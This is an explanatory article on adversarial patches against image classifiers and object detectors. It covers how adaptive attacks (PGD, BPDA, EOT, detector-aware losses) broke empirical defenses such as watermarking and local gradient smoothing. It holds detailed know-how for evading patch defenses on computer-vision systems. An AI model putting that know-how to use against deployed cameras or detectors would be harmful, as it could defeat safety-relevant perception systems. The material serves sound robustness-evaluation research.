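# Adaptive attacks that broke empirical defenses against adversarial patches

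## Adversarial patches, the defenses against them, and what an adaptive attacker knows

An adversarial patch is a confined region of an image whose pixels an attacker may set freely to make a computer-vision model fail. Outside the laboratory, it would usually be a printed sticker or poster in a camera's view. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) introduced the attack in *Adversarial Patch*. They photographed a tabletop with a banana and a notebook on it, and VGG16, a standard image classifier, labelled the photograph "banana" with 97% confidence. After they put a printed sticker on the table, VGG16 labelled the scene "toaster" with 99% confidence.

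Researchers already knew that neural networks fail on adversarial examples, which are inputs deliberately altered to cause errors. Most earlier attacks changed every pixel by an amount too small for a person to notice. A patch changes few pixels but can change them by any amount. It is plainly visible, but many systems run with no human checking each input. Brown and colleagues also pointed out that their attacker does not need to know the scene in advance and could post the patch online for others to print. They conjecture that the patch works because a photograph may contain several things but has only one correct label, so a classifier learns to pick out the most salient item, and an optimized patch can be more salient than any real object.

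Many defenses followed. Several scored well against patches made for the undefended model but lost most of the robustness they had added once an attacker optimized against the defense itself.

### The attacker's limits and robust accuracy

Let $x$ be an image with pixel values between 0 and 1, $y$ its correct label and $f$ the classifier. The operator $A(x,p,l)$ places patch $p$ on $x$ at location $l$ and leaves every other pixel unchanged. Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches*, write $\mathbb{P}$ for the set of patches the attacker may use and $\mathbb{L}$ for the set of allowed locations. In a common setup, $\mathbb{P}$ contains every square patch of one size, say 42 by 42 pixels (about 2% of the image in their tests), with any pixel values from 0 to 1. $\mathbb{L}$ may cover the whole image or, for a weaker attacker, only its corners.

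Robust accuracy is the share of images that the model still classifies correctly under the strongest attack these limits allow:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\min_{p\in\mathbb{P},\;l\in\mathbb{L}}\mathbf{1}\{f(A(x,p,l))=y\}\Big]$$

The term $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 when the answer is right and 0 when it is wrong. The minimum selects the patch and location that are worst for the defender, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over images. An image therefore counts as correct only if the answer is right for every allowed patch in every allowed location.

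The minimum is taken inside the average, so this attacker can choose a new patch for each image, whereas the toaster sticker was universal, meaning one patch for all scenes. Per-image patches are a harder test for a defense because the attacker can always use the universal patch instead.

### How an attacker finds a patch

The attacker starts from a loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. For classifiers this is usually cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct class. The loss is about 0.03 at a probability of 0.97 and about 4.6 at 0.01. The attacker keeps the model's weights fixed and adjusts the patch's pixels to raise the loss, whereas training adjusts the weights to lower it.

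To know which way to adjust them, the attacker computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the patch, which gives, for each pixel, the direction in which a small change would raise the loss. Every pixel then moves one small step $\alpha$ in its own direction. Some may now lie outside the permitted range, so a projection, written $\Pi$, moves them back to the nearest permitted value. The attacker repeats this many times:

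$$p^{t+1}=\Pi_{\mathbb{P}}\Big(p^{t}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{p}\,L(f(A(x,p^{t},l)),y)\big)\Big)$$

Liu, Levine and colleagues (2021), in *Segment and Complete*, ran this procedure against object detectors for 200 steps with $\alpha=0.01$. In one step, a positive gradient raises a pixel from 0.50 to 0.51 but leaves a pixel at 1.00 unchanged. The 200 steps add up to 2.00, twice the range from black to white, which is enough for each pixel to reach any value.

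This procedure has two common names. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, called it the basic iterative method, but later papers mostly call it the iterative fast gradient sign method, or IFGSM. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used the name projected gradient descent, or PGD ("descent" because it descends on the negative of the loss). According to Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, the two methods are nearly identical except that PGD starts from a random point. Both originally kept every pixel close to its starting value in the image, but for a patch the projection only has to keep pixel values between 0 and 1.

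An attacker who wants one particular wrong answer $\hat{y}$ raises the probability of that class instead. Brown and colleagues did this while averaging over images $x$, locations $l$ and random rotations and scalings $t$, which is why one sticker worked in many scenes:

$$\hat{p}=\arg\max_{p}\;\mathbb{E}_{x,t,l}\big[\log \Pr(\hat{y}\mid A(x,p,l,t))\big]$$

The search is not guaranteed to succeed. The evidence that it usually does well on an ordinary network comes from Mądry and colleagues, who restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses were close together. They used small images of digits and objects, slight changes to all pixels, and models with usable gradients. A defense can easily make the gradients unusable.

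### Why a score under attack is only an upper bound

The definition of robust accuracy takes a minimum over every allowed patch, and nobody can try them all. A paper therefore reports accuracy under the attacks its authors ran.

Suppose a defended classifier gets 90 of 100 images right when there is no patch. One attack fools it on 30 of those 90 and another fools it on 35, so its accuracy is 60% under the first attack and 55% under the second. If 20 images fall to both attacks, then 45 fall to at least one, and only 45 survive both. The robust accuracy is therefore at most 45%, and further attacks could lower that figure, even to zero, but never raise it. For this reason Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, recommend counting the best attack on each image instead of reporting the attack with the best average. They also note that an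 attacker needs only one successful attack, while a defender has to show that none exists.

Defenses supported only by experiments of this sort are called empirical defenses. Their scores are upper bounds on robustness and can be far too high. A certified defense comes with a proof that no patch within stated limits can change the output, so its certified accuracy is a lower bound. *PatchCleanser* (2021) is a certified defense that works with any image classifier.

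Chiang and colleagues trained a certified classifier on CIFAR-10, a collection of very small photographs, and attacked it with 5-by-5 patches. The classifier got 29.1% of images right under attack, and the proof guaranteed 24.9%, so its true robust accuracy lay between those figures. On clean images it scored only 33.9%, compared with 66.5% for an undefended model.

### Attacks on object detectors, and how to read the scores

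A classifier gives one label to a whole picture. An object detector draws a box around each object and gives each box a label and a confidence score, so an attacker can cause more kinds of error. A patch can hide an object by making its box disappear, cause a false detection by producing a box where there is no object, or leave the box in place and change its label.

The attacker chooses among these through the loss. To hide a person, for instance, the attacker lowers the confidence the detector assigns to that person. Liu and colleagues instead raised the detector's whole training loss, which covers both the positions and the labels of boxes, and their patches both hid some objects and produced spurious ones. A patch in one corner of an image can disturb results some distance away, because detectors use an object's surroundings to recognize it.

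Average precision scores a detector from 0 to 100 on how many objects of a class it finds and how few false boxes it draws. AP50 is that score when a box counts as correct if it overlaps the true box by at least 50%. mAP is the mean of average precision over all object classes. Attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the patch does what the attacker wanted. Higher AP50 and mAP and a lower attack success rate are better for the defender.

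Even a good detector scores far below 100 mAP on hard data. Liu and colleagues tested Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector, on 1,000 everyday photographs from the COCO collection. It scored 49.0 mAP on the clean pictures and 14.4 with a 100-by-100 patch, so a defended score in the mid-forties would mean an almost full recovery. Success rates are harder to compare across papers, since each team sets its own threshold. On photographs of real printed patches, they counted a success when the detector reported the attacker's chosen object with confidence above 0.30, in a box overlapping the patch by at least 0.10. A stricter overlap rule would have produced a lower rate from the same photographs.

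### What empirical defenses do to the image

Most empirical defenses against patches leave the model unchanged and process the image before the model receives it. In *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) compared nine such defenses and grouped them by principle. These groups also largely match what the defenses do to the image.

Some defenses find the patch by a hand-written rule. Local gradient smoothing is an early example. Its designers noticed that pixel values inside patches tend to change sharply from one pixel to the next, so the defense dims the areas where that happens. (The "gradient" in its name is this change between neighboring pixels, which has nothing to do with the gradient of the loss.)

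Other defenses train a network to find the patch. Segment and Complete, by Liu and colleagues, trains a network on attacked images to mark which pixels belong to a patch, then blanks out the marked region. Ad-YOLO trains the detector itself to recognize patches as an additional object class.

A third approach uses a generative model, a network that has learned what ordinary pictures look like, to cover or regenerate parts of the image. DIFFender and NutNet both use such a model to pick out regions that look out of place. The approaches overlap somewhat, because a defense that finds a patch usually then paints over it. Adversarial training instead changes the model, by training it on attacked examples until it learns to resist them. Defenders often use it to harden the network that looks for patches.

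### Static and adaptive attacks

Write $D$ for whatever the defense does to the image, so that the defended model computes $f(D(x))$. A static attack, also called non-adaptive, ignores $D$. The attacker looks for a patch that raises

$$L\big(f(A(x,p,l)),\,y\big)$$

on the undefended model, and only afterwards does anyone run the patched image through the defense. In an adaptive attack the defense is inside the function that the attacker optimizes:

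$$L\big(f(D(A(x,p,l))),\,y\big)$$

Most later work follows Athalye and colleagues' definition of an adaptive attack. The attacker designs the attack after the defender has completely specified the defense, uses knowledge of how the defense works, and is limited only by the threat model, which states the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge. Because the attack must come after the defense, a defender who responds by changing a threshold has created a new defense, and the attacker may adapt to that one too.

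An adaptive attacker normally has white-box access and knows the design and parameters of both the model and the defense. If the defense makes random choices, the attacker knows their distribution but not the draws for a given run. Evaluators assume this much knowledge mainly because a defender cannot count on keeping a method secret.

Apart from knowing the defense, the adaptive attacker works with the same images, patch size, permitted locations and pixel range as the static one. If a defense is claimed to withstand 42-by-42 patches, beating it with a 60-by-60 patch may be worth knowing, but it does not break the defense by the standard of Carlini and colleagues. Because the limits are equal, a drop from the static score to the adaptive one shows how much of the benefit depended on the attacker not knowing about the defense.

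In theory, an adaptive attacker never does worse than a static one, since any patch the static attacker finds is also available to the adaptive one. In practice, the adaptive search sometimes does worse because $D$ may contain a hard threshold, whose gradient is zero almost everywhere, or a random step that changes the gradient's direction each time. Standard remedies include replacing the step that blocks the gradient with a smooth approximation (BPDA), averaging over the randomness (EOT), and adding a loss term that favors patches that escape detection. But the attacker has to choose and fit these for each defense, and a poor fit yields high accuracy that can be mistaken for robustness.

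Calling an evaluation "adaptive" therefore does not guarantee that it was a strong test. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) examined thirteen defenses from leading machine-learning conferences and circumvented all of them, although their designers had tested almost all of them with adaptive attacks. The paper found that designers often reused an adaptive attack that had beaten an earlier defense, without working out how to aim it at their own. Those defenses dealt with slight changes spread over an input, not with patches, but the same mistake can be made when testing patch defenses.

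## How an attacker gets past steps that block gradients

An attacker who optimizes against a defended model needs the gradient of the whole system, defense included, and most patch defenses contain a step that has no useful gradient. Write the defended model as $f(g(x))$, where $x$ is now the image with the patch already on it, $g$ is the defense (the $D$ of the earlier formulas) and $f$ is the model behind it. The chain rule splits the gradient into two factors:

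$$\nabla_x f(g(x)) = J_g(x)^{\top}\;\nabla_z f(z)\big|_{z=g(x)}$$

The first factor, the Jacobian $J_g$, measures how each pixel of the processed image changes with each pixel of the original. The second measures how the model's output changes with the processed image. If the Jacobian is zero, so is the product, however easy the model is to fool.

A hard mask produces these zero gradients. A defense that uses one typically computes a suspicion score for each block of pixels and blanks the blocks that score above a threshold. A tiny change to one pixel almost never moves a block's score across the threshold, so the mask stays the same. The output inside a blanked block is black whatever the patch contains.

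A two-pixel example shows how a defense can block gradients. Pixel $a$ is fixed at 0.2, and the attacker sets its neighbor $b$ between 0 and 1 to maximize the model's score for a wrong answer, $3b$. The defense sets $b$ to 0 if $|b-a|$ exceeds 0.5, which happens whenever $b$ is above 0.7. A static attacker picks $b=1$, which scores 3 on the undefended model and 0 on the defended one. An adaptive attacker who starts at $b=1$ and computes the true gradient gets a gradient of 0, because the defense also erases nearby values such as 0.99 and 0.98. The attack therefore stays at $b=1$ however many steps it runs, even though $b=0.7$ would pass the defense and score 2.1.

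An attacker who started at $b=0.3$ would climb toward 0.7. But a real patch has thousands of pixels, and some blocks are likely to cross the threshold early and then stop changing.

### Gradient masking and its three types

Gradient masking makes gradients useless without making the model robust. It is common among published defenses. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defenses accepted at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2018 whose designers claimed white-box robustness, and found that seven relied on masking. Their attacks defeated six of the seven completely and the other partially.

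"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" distinguishes three types. A shattered gradient is missing or wrong, usually because the defense contains a step such as thresholding or rounding, and sometimes because an otherwise smooth computation is numerically unstable. A stochastic gradient depends on random choices the defense makes at test time, so computing it twice on the same image gives different results. Vanishing and exploding gradients come from defenses that run a long loop in which each pass takes the previous pass's output as input. The gradient through the loop is a product with one factor per pass. Fifty factors of 0.8 multiply to about 0.00001, and fifty factors of 1.2 to about 9,000. One defense can combine several types.

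Gradient masking often produces results that should be impossible. A white-box attack, for example, should never do worse than one that uses less knowledge of the model. Thermometer encoding replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros (at ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000). Its designers combined it with adversarial training and reported 80% accuracy under their white-box attack, but adversarial images transferred from a different network lowered accuracy to 67%. Another warning sign is an attack that still fails when the attacker may change the image without limit.

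### BPDA: the real defense forward, a substitute backward

The standard way around shattered gradients is backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which Athalye and colleagues introduced. The forward pass runs a network from input to output, and the backward pass computes gradients from output back to input. One step of a BPDA attack goes as follows.

1. Run the real defense on the current patched image $\hat{x}$ to get $g(\hat{x})$, and run the model on the result.
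2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to $g(\hat{x})$. This part is exact, since the model itself is differentiable.
3. To carry that gradient back through the defense, use the derivative of a smooth function that behaves roughly like $g$.
4. Update the patch, move its pixels back into the permitted range, and start again with the real defense.

The simplest substitute is the identity function, which returns its input unchanged and has derivative 1. The first factor in the chain rule then drops out:

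$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\big|_{x=\hat{x}} \approx \nabla_x f(x)\big|_{x=g(\hat{x})}$$

This special case is the straight-through estimator, which researchers first used to train networks that contain hard thresholds. *advertorch v0.1* (Ding, Wang and Jin, 2019) describes an attack library in which wrapping a defense this way takes one line of code.

BPDA uses the substitute only on the backward pass. When Athalye and colleagues also used it on the forward pass, the attack either failed completely or became many times weaker, depending on the defense, probably because it was then optimized against the substitute instead of the real defense. Even when used correctly, BPDA gives only approximate gradients, so the attack often needs more steps.

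Some defenses need a better substitute than the identity. Thermometer encoding turns one number into a row of ten, so its output has a different shape from its input. Athalye and colleagues replaced each entry's jump from 0 to 1 with a ramp that starts at the same point. For a pixel at 0.66, the ramp that starts at 0.6 has slope 1, while the true step has slope 0. Without adversarial training, the encoded network had 50% accuracy under its designers' own attack and 0% under the attack that used the ramp. With adversarial training, its accuracy fell from 80% to 30%, which is worse than adversarial training achieves without the encoding.

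The identity is a reasonable substitute when $g(x)\approx x$, meaning the defense returns nearly the same image it received. JPEG compression and reducing the number of color levels meet this condition, and Athalye and colleagues defeated both with the identity. Chiang and colleagues also used it to defeat digital watermarking, an early patch defense. But Tramèr and colleagues warn that BPDA does not work on every non-differentiable function. In their view, the function must already be almost differentiable.

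A defense that erases pixels meets the condition outside the mask, where it returns the image unchanged, but violates it inside, where it returns black. In the two-pixel example, identity BPDA at $b=1$ gives a gradient of $3\times 1=3$, so the attacker tries to increase $b$. But $b$ is already at its maximum, so it stays at 1, the defense erases it, and the score is still 0. The gradient now correctly reflects what the model responds to, but it contains no information about the threshold.

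In *Detection Defenses*, Scheurer, Schmalfuss and colleagues (2023) attacked two patch defenses placed in front of optical-flow networks, which estimate motion between two video frames. The defenses were local gradient smoothing and inpainting with Laplacian prior (ILP), which fills suspicious areas with colors from their edges. Both compare the contrast in each block with a threshold, and the researchers replaced that step with the identity when computing gradients. Smoothing can also darken a pixel past black, and the defense then clips it to black. This clipping caused most of the lost gradients, so they used slope 1 for values within the valid range and 0 for the rest. Differentiating the inpainting was too slow, so they passed the gradient through untouched pixels and set it to 0 for filled-in ones.

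Those zero gradients are accurate, because an erased pixel has no effect on the model. But they give the attacker no direction to follow in the very areas the defense has caught.

### Adding a term to escape detection

The attacker therefore adds a second objective to the loss:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\, L_{\text{evade}}$$

$L_{\text{task}}$ rises as the model's answer gets worse, $L_{\text{evade}}$ rises as the patch looks less suspicious to the defense, and the weight $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. Such losses are called detector-aware.

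For the two pixels, a suitable second term is a penalty on the amount by which the contrast exceeds the limit, with a weight of 5:

$$L = 3b - 5\max(0,\;|b-a|-0.5)$$

When $b$ is above 0.7, the model contributes 3 to the gradient and the penalty contributes $-5$, so the net gradient is $-2$ and $b$ decreases. Below 0.7, the penalty is zero, so the gradient is 3 and $b$ increases.

| Value of $b$ | Score after the defense | True gradient | Identity BPDA | BPDA with penalty |
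|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | −2 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 3 | −2 |
| 0.6 | 1.8 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

With small steps, $b$ settles at 0.7, where the defense does not mask it and the score is 2.1. No value of $b$ gives the attacker a better score against this defense. BPDA let the model's gradient reach the pixel, and the penalty added information about the threshold. The attack needed both. Without BPDA, the penalty would still bring $b$ down from 1, but in a real defense the attacker would get no gradient from the model wherever the mask applied.

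Scheurer and colleagues did the same with patches. They penalized contrast within the patch, using the same measure of contrast as the defense they were attacking. On FlowNetC, an older optical-flow network, a static patch shifted the estimated motion by 73.74 on average without a defense and by 4.66 with ILP. The adaptive patch raised the shift with ILP to 55.26. The other six networks they tested did worse with either defense than without one, even under static attack, so there was little protection for an adaptive attack to remove.

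### Why the weight is hard to set

In the two-pixel example, a weight of 2 would fail because the net gradient at $b=1$ would be $3-2=+1$, and $b$ would stay stuck. The weight has to exceed the model's slope, which is 3. An attacker on a real network does not know the slope in advance. It differs from image to image and changes as the patch changes.

The attack can also fail if it penalizes all contrast, with $\lambda|b-a|$, instead of only the excess over the limit. If $\lambda$ is below 3, $b$ rises to 1 and the defense erases it. If $\lambda$ is above 3, $b$ falls to 0.2, where it matches its neighbor and scores only 0.6. No weight makes $b$ settle at 0.7, though an attacker who saves the best value seen during optimization could still find that value.

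Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021), in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, use the term perturbation waste for this kind of failure, in which the attack escapes the detector by a wide margin but leaves the model's answer correct, or fools the model by a wide margin but is detected. They point out that a weight must work at both the start and the end of the search, and that in the worst case no single value does.

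Attackers usually search for the weight by trying a value, then raising or lowering it depending on whether the attack succeeds. A weight found for one defense does not carry over to another. Scheurer and colleagues used 0.00000001. *Embodied Active Defense* (2024), which tested a defense that moves its camera to get a better view, tried to make the camera stand still and found that a weight of 100 worked best.

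The search for a weight can also fail altogether. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, note that no constant weight works for a loss that varies over several orders of magnitude. Cross-entropy is such a loss. According to Tramèr and colleagues, its gradient is often 0.00001 or smaller when a classifier is confident, and can reach 1 when two classes are nearly tied. A weight chosen at one point in the attack can therefore be wrong by a factor of 100,000 at another. For this reason, many attacks use the classifier's raw class scores, before they are converted to probabilities.

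Carlini and Wagner also found a way to avoid the weight for one detector, by merging it with the classifier. They added an extra class, "adversarial", with the score

$$(Z_D(x)+1)\cdot\max_j Z_F(x)_j$$

where $Z_D$ is the detector's score, positive when it flags the image, and $Z_F$ holds the classifier's scores. If the top class scores 10 and $Z_D$ is 0.2, the extra class scores 12 and wins. If $Z_D$ is $-0.2$, it scores 8 and loses. The attacker then runs an ordinary attack on the merged classifier, aiming for any wrong class except the extra one. This succeeded every time.

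### Treating detection as a limit

The attacker can also treat evading detection as a hard constraint and raise $L_{\text{task}}$ only among patches that the defense does not flag. In the two-pixel example, this means raising $3b$ while keeping $b$ at or below 0.7, which gives $b = 0.7$ without needing $\lambda$. This works well when the attacker can write the detection rule as a simple limit on the pixels. When the detector is a neural network, the set of patches it accepts has no simple shape, and the attacker has no easy way to move a flagged patch back into that set.

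The selective attack by Bryniarski and colleagues checks at each step whether the image already gets the wrong label. It follows only the classifier's gradient if the image does not, and only the detector's gradient if it does. The attack therefore needs no weight to balance the two objectives.

The two gradients may point in opposite directions, however, and then each step undoes the one before. Their orthogonal attack removes from the chosen gradient whatever part lies along the other:

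$$u = \nabla L_{\text{task}} - \frac{\nabla L_{\text{task}}\cdot\nabla L_{\text{evade}}}{\|\nabla L_{\text{evade}}\|^2}\,\nabla L_{\text{evade}}$$

If the first gradient over two pixels is $(3,1)$ and the second is $(-2,0)$, removing the first gradient's component along the second leaves $(0,1)$. The attacker then changes only the second pixel, which the detector ignores.

Bryniarski and colleagues used the selective and orthogonal attacks on four detectors that nobody had yet broken. With the detectors set to reject 5% of clean images, the attacks reduced the protected classifiers' accuracy to 0% without any attacked image being flagged. These detectors guarded against slight changes to every pixel, not against patches. Neither attack was better against every detector. Under a tight limit on the changes, the selective attack succeeded 83% of the time against a detector that uses the network's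 internal activations, while the orthogonal attack succeeded 37% of the time. Against a defense that plants decoy weaknesses in the network, with the detector set so strictly that it rejected half of all clean images, the orthogonal attack succeeded 93% of the time and the selective attack about 50%. Bryniarski and colleagues advise against applying their method without checking that it suits the defense.

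### EOT: averaging over random choices

BPDA does not help with a defense that makes random choices. A gradient computed from one run is correct for that run, but the next run will use different choices. The remedy, expectation over transformation (EOT), was developed for a different problem. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) introduced it in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* to make objects that keep fooling a classifier as the camera moves. They 3D-printed a turtle with an altered surface pattern and photographed it 100 times from varied viewpoints. The classifier labelled it a rifle in 82 photographs and a turtle in 2.

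Their search, like the one behind the toaster sticker, raised the average result over many transformations. Write $g_r$ for the defense when its random choices come out as $r$. The gradient of the average equals the average of the gradients, and the attacker can estimate that by sampling:

$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_r\big[f(g_r(x))\big] = \mathbb{E}_r\big[\nabla_x f(g_r(x))\big] \approx \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\nabla_x f(g_{r_i}(x))$$

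At every step the attacker runs the defense $k$ times with fresh random choices, computes $k$ gradients and moves along their mean.

The same formula works for camera angles and for a defense's own randomness, and the *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), a software library, handles both with one routine. An attacker averages over angles, lighting and printing errors so that a patch will survive physical conditions. The distribution of those conditions is unknown, so the attacker has to guess it, and a patch that works in simulation may fail on the street. Averaging over a defense's random choices gives the attacker a usable gradient, and it requires no guess because running the defense samples its true distribution. An attacker who uses a printed patch against a randomized defense needs both kinds of averaging.

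Designers have overestimated how many samples an attacker needs. One of the seven defenses from 2018 resized each image to a random width between 299 and 330 pixels, then padded it at random to 331, which gives about 12,500 outcomes. The designers attacked a small fixed set of these, which left 32.8% accuracy, and considered a larger attack computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues drew new samples at each step of the attack and reduced accuracy to 0%, counting an image as broken only if the model got it wrong in all ten runs. Against another of the seven, which switches off parts of the network at random, ten samples per step were enough.

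The number of gradient computations grows in proportion to $k$, the number of draws per step. An attack with 200 steps and 40 draws per step needs 8,000 gradient computations per image instead of 200. The error of the average shrinks only with the square root of $k$, so halving it takes four times as many draws. Athalye and Engstrom's team faced the same problem with 3D rendering. They averaged over 40 views at each step, but reused up to 80% of them from one step to the next.

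An attack that uses too few random draws per step makes a randomized defense look better than it is. *DRIFT* (2025) attacked one such defense with 5, 10 and 20 draws per step, and accuracy fell with each increase. When the attacker could change each pixel by up to 1/255, going from 10 draws to 20 lowered accuracy by about one more point. At 8/255 it lowered accuracy by more than six points, so using more than 20 draws would probably have lowered it further.

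Too few draws can also make an attack look more successful than it is. If a defense gets an image wrong in 40% of its runs, a single run may count as a successful attack even though the defense is usually right. *Stochastic Security* (2020) puts the usual number of draws at around 10 to 30, and argues that evaluators should judge a random defense by its average output, using enough runs for an accurate average.

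### Defenses that combine several obstacles

Many defenses are both random and non-differentiable, so the attacker needs BPDA and EOT together. The same is true of defenses built on diffusion models, which add random noise to an image and then remove it. ME-Net drops pixels at random and reconstructs the picture from the rest. Its designers tested it with identity BPDA but did not average over the random choices. When Tramèr and colleagues repeated that attack on a model without adversarial training, accuracy was 35%. Averaging over 40 random masks at each step reduced it to 15%.

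They then found that the identity was a poor approximation for one of the reconstruction methods, whose output looked much like the image with its pixels still missing. But the attack was slightly weaker when they used BPDA only for the reconstruction step and the true gradient for the rest. The classifier kept about 10% accuracy under attack even without any preprocessing, so a better substitute probably couldn't have improved the attack much. A poor match between $g(x)$ and $x$ is a reason to try other substitutes, but it does not always ruin the attack.

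Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Advanced Adversarial Attacks with More Advanced Gradient Obfuscation Techniques*, tried to build defenses that could withstand both BPDA and EOT. They looked for random, non-differentiable processing steps that preserve the model's answer but change the image so much that the identity would be a bad substitute. They report attack success below 7% after 10,000 rounds of BPDA combined with EOT.

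That figure is a doubtful measure of robustness for two reasons. They counted only targeted attacks, in which the attacker must produce one particular wrong label, which is much harder than producing any wrong label. They also argue that EOT cannot work on a non-differentiable defense, but Athalye and colleagues had already reduced two randomized, non-differentiable defenses to 0% accuracy by combining EOT with BPDA.

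Long loops need a different approach. PixelDefend, one of the 2018 defenses, uses a generative model to rebuild the image step by step into something more like an ordinary picture. Its designers thought nobody could attack it end to end, because doing so would take too much computation and the gradients would vanish. Athalye and colleagues replaced the entire loop with a substitute on the backward pass, and accuracy fell from the reported 46% to 9%.

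The other method is reparameterization. The attacker looks for a differentiable function $h$ whose outputs the defense leaves unchanged, so that $g(h(z))=h(z)$, and searches over $z$ instead of the image. The attacker can then leave the defense out of the gradient calculation. For the two pixels, the attacker can set $b$ to 0.7 times a number between 0 and 1, because the defense never changes such a value.

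Xiao and Zheng (2019), in *One Man's Trash is Another Man's Treasure*, built a defense that they believed would resist both BPDA and reparameterization. It runs an adversarial attack against a second, fixed network on every incoming image, then passes the result to the classifier. BPDA found adversarial examples when this inner attack ran for one or two steps, but hardly any when it ran for more than four, because the substitute's error built up with each step. Reparameterization would need a function that directly produces adversarial examples for the second network, and they consider such a function very unlikely to exist.

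That argument rules out two routes, but an attacker may have others. Tramèr and colleagues attacked a network designed so that its output jumps at the slightest change in the input, which makes the gradient at any one point useless. For each step, they averaged the gradients at 20,000 randomly shifted copies of the image, and accuracy fell from a reported 13.1% to 0%. With adversarial training added, it fell from 50.0% to 0.16%.

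## Digital watermarking and local gradient smoothing: the first defenses broken

Two of the earliest defenses against adversarial patches appeared in 2018. Hayes, in *On Visible Adversarial Perturbations & Digital Watermarking*, proposed finding the patch through its influence on the classifier and blacking it out. Naseer, Khan and Porikli, in *Local Gradients Smoothing*, proposed darkening the areas where pixel values change sharply. Both papers included adaptive tests, but those tests missed weaknesses that Chiang and colleagues exposed in 2020 with a standard iterative attack.

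The word "gradient" means something different in each defense. Watermarking uses the gradient of the classifier's output with respect to each pixel, which is close to what an attacker computes. Smoothing uses the change between neighboring pixels, called the "image gradient" below.

### How watermarking masks a patch

Hayes compared a patch to a watermark stamped on a photograph and borrowed ideas from research on removing watermarks. The defense relies on the fact that a patch has to dominate the classifier's decision, so the pixels that matter most to that decision cluster inside the patch. In an ordinary photograph, they are more spread out.

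1. Run the classifier on the image and note the label it gives.
2. Compute a saliency map, which scores each pixel by its influence on that label. Hayes used guided backpropagation, a variant of the usual gradient calculation that drops negative signals on the way back through the network.
3. Mark every pixel whose score exceeds a threshold.
4. Close small holes in the marked areas and discard areas below a minimum size.
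5. Set the remaining marked pixels to black and classify the image again.

Hayes called this the blind version because the defense has to find the patch by itself. Only the non-blind version, which is given the patch's location, fills the area with colors estimated from its surroundings, working inward from the edge. It is hardly a realistic defense because, as Naseer and colleagues pointed out, the threat is over once the defender knows where the patch is.

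Hayes tested the blind version on 400 images from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, with the classifier VGG-19. Most of the patches came from LaVAN, an attack that makes a patch for one image at one location. When patches covered 2% of the image and aimed at a particular wrong label with 90% confidence, the defense restored the correct label in 98% of cases. When the attacker accepted any wrong label, the defense restored the correct one in 63% of cases, and in 40% when patches covered 5% of the image. The defense also caused errors on 12% of the clean images that VGG-19 had classified correctly, lowering its accuracy from 74.2% to 65.4%.

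The defense did worse against Hayes's untargeted attack than against the targeted one. The untargeted attack stopped as soon as the label changed, so its patches had only slightly more influence than the real object. They left a fainter trace in the saliency map, and the defense missed more of them. An attacker can therefore evade watermarking by using a weaker patch.

### Hayes's own adaptive attack

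Hayes also considered an attacker who knows about the defense, and pointed out that running the targeted attack through the defended model would fail. Once the patch's trace in the saliency map exceeds the minimum size, the attack runs into the hard-mask problem described in the previous section. Hayes did not use a substitute gradient to get around this problem.

Hayes let the attacker spread the altered pixels, still 2% of the image, over a larger area and remove clusters, so that no marked area would reach the defense's minimum size. The attacker did not know the defense's thresholds and had to estimate them during the attack. The defense restored 91.2% of labels when the pixels had to stay within an area covering 5% of the image, 73.3% when they could spread over 10%, 29.9% over 25%, and 4.6% when they could go anywhere.

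Hayes argued that a real attacker, such as someone sending a picture to an online classifier, would have no reason to stay within a small region. That is fair, but pixels scattered across a whole image are not a patch, so the result does not show that the defense fails against patches. Hayes also concluded that an attacker confined to a small region could not get past watermarking, but the evidence was weak because that attacker had no usable gradient inside the mask.

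### How smoothing darkens a patch

For each pixel, smoothing first computes the size of the image gradient, where $a$ and $b$ are the horizontal and vertical directions:

$$\|\nabla x(a,b)\| = \sqrt{\left(\frac{\partial x}{\partial a}\right)^2+\left(\frac{\partial x}{\partial b}\right)^2}$$

It then rescales these values so that the smallest in the image becomes 0 and the largest becomes 1. The result is $g(x)$. Next, it divides $g(x)$ into overlapping windows of 15 by 15 pixels and computes the average in each. If the average is 0.1 or less, it sets $g$ to zero throughout that window, so the window passes through unchanged. Finally, it multiplies every pixel by a factor that falls as $g$ rises:

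$$T(x) = x\odot(1-\lambda\, g(x))$$

Here $\odot$ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication, and $\lambda$ controls the strength of the effect. Naseer and colleagues mostly used $\lambda=2.3$ and clipped $\lambda g(x)$ to $[0, 1]$.

In a window that the defense has flagged, a pixel with value 0.8 drops to about 0.62 if its $g$ is 0.1 and to about 0.25 if its $g$ is 0.3. It turns black if $g$ is about 0.43 or higher. Despite its name, the defense darkens pixels rather than blending them with their neighbors as blurring would, and a high-contrast patch comes out mostly black. The window test keeps the formula from darkening every edge in the image.

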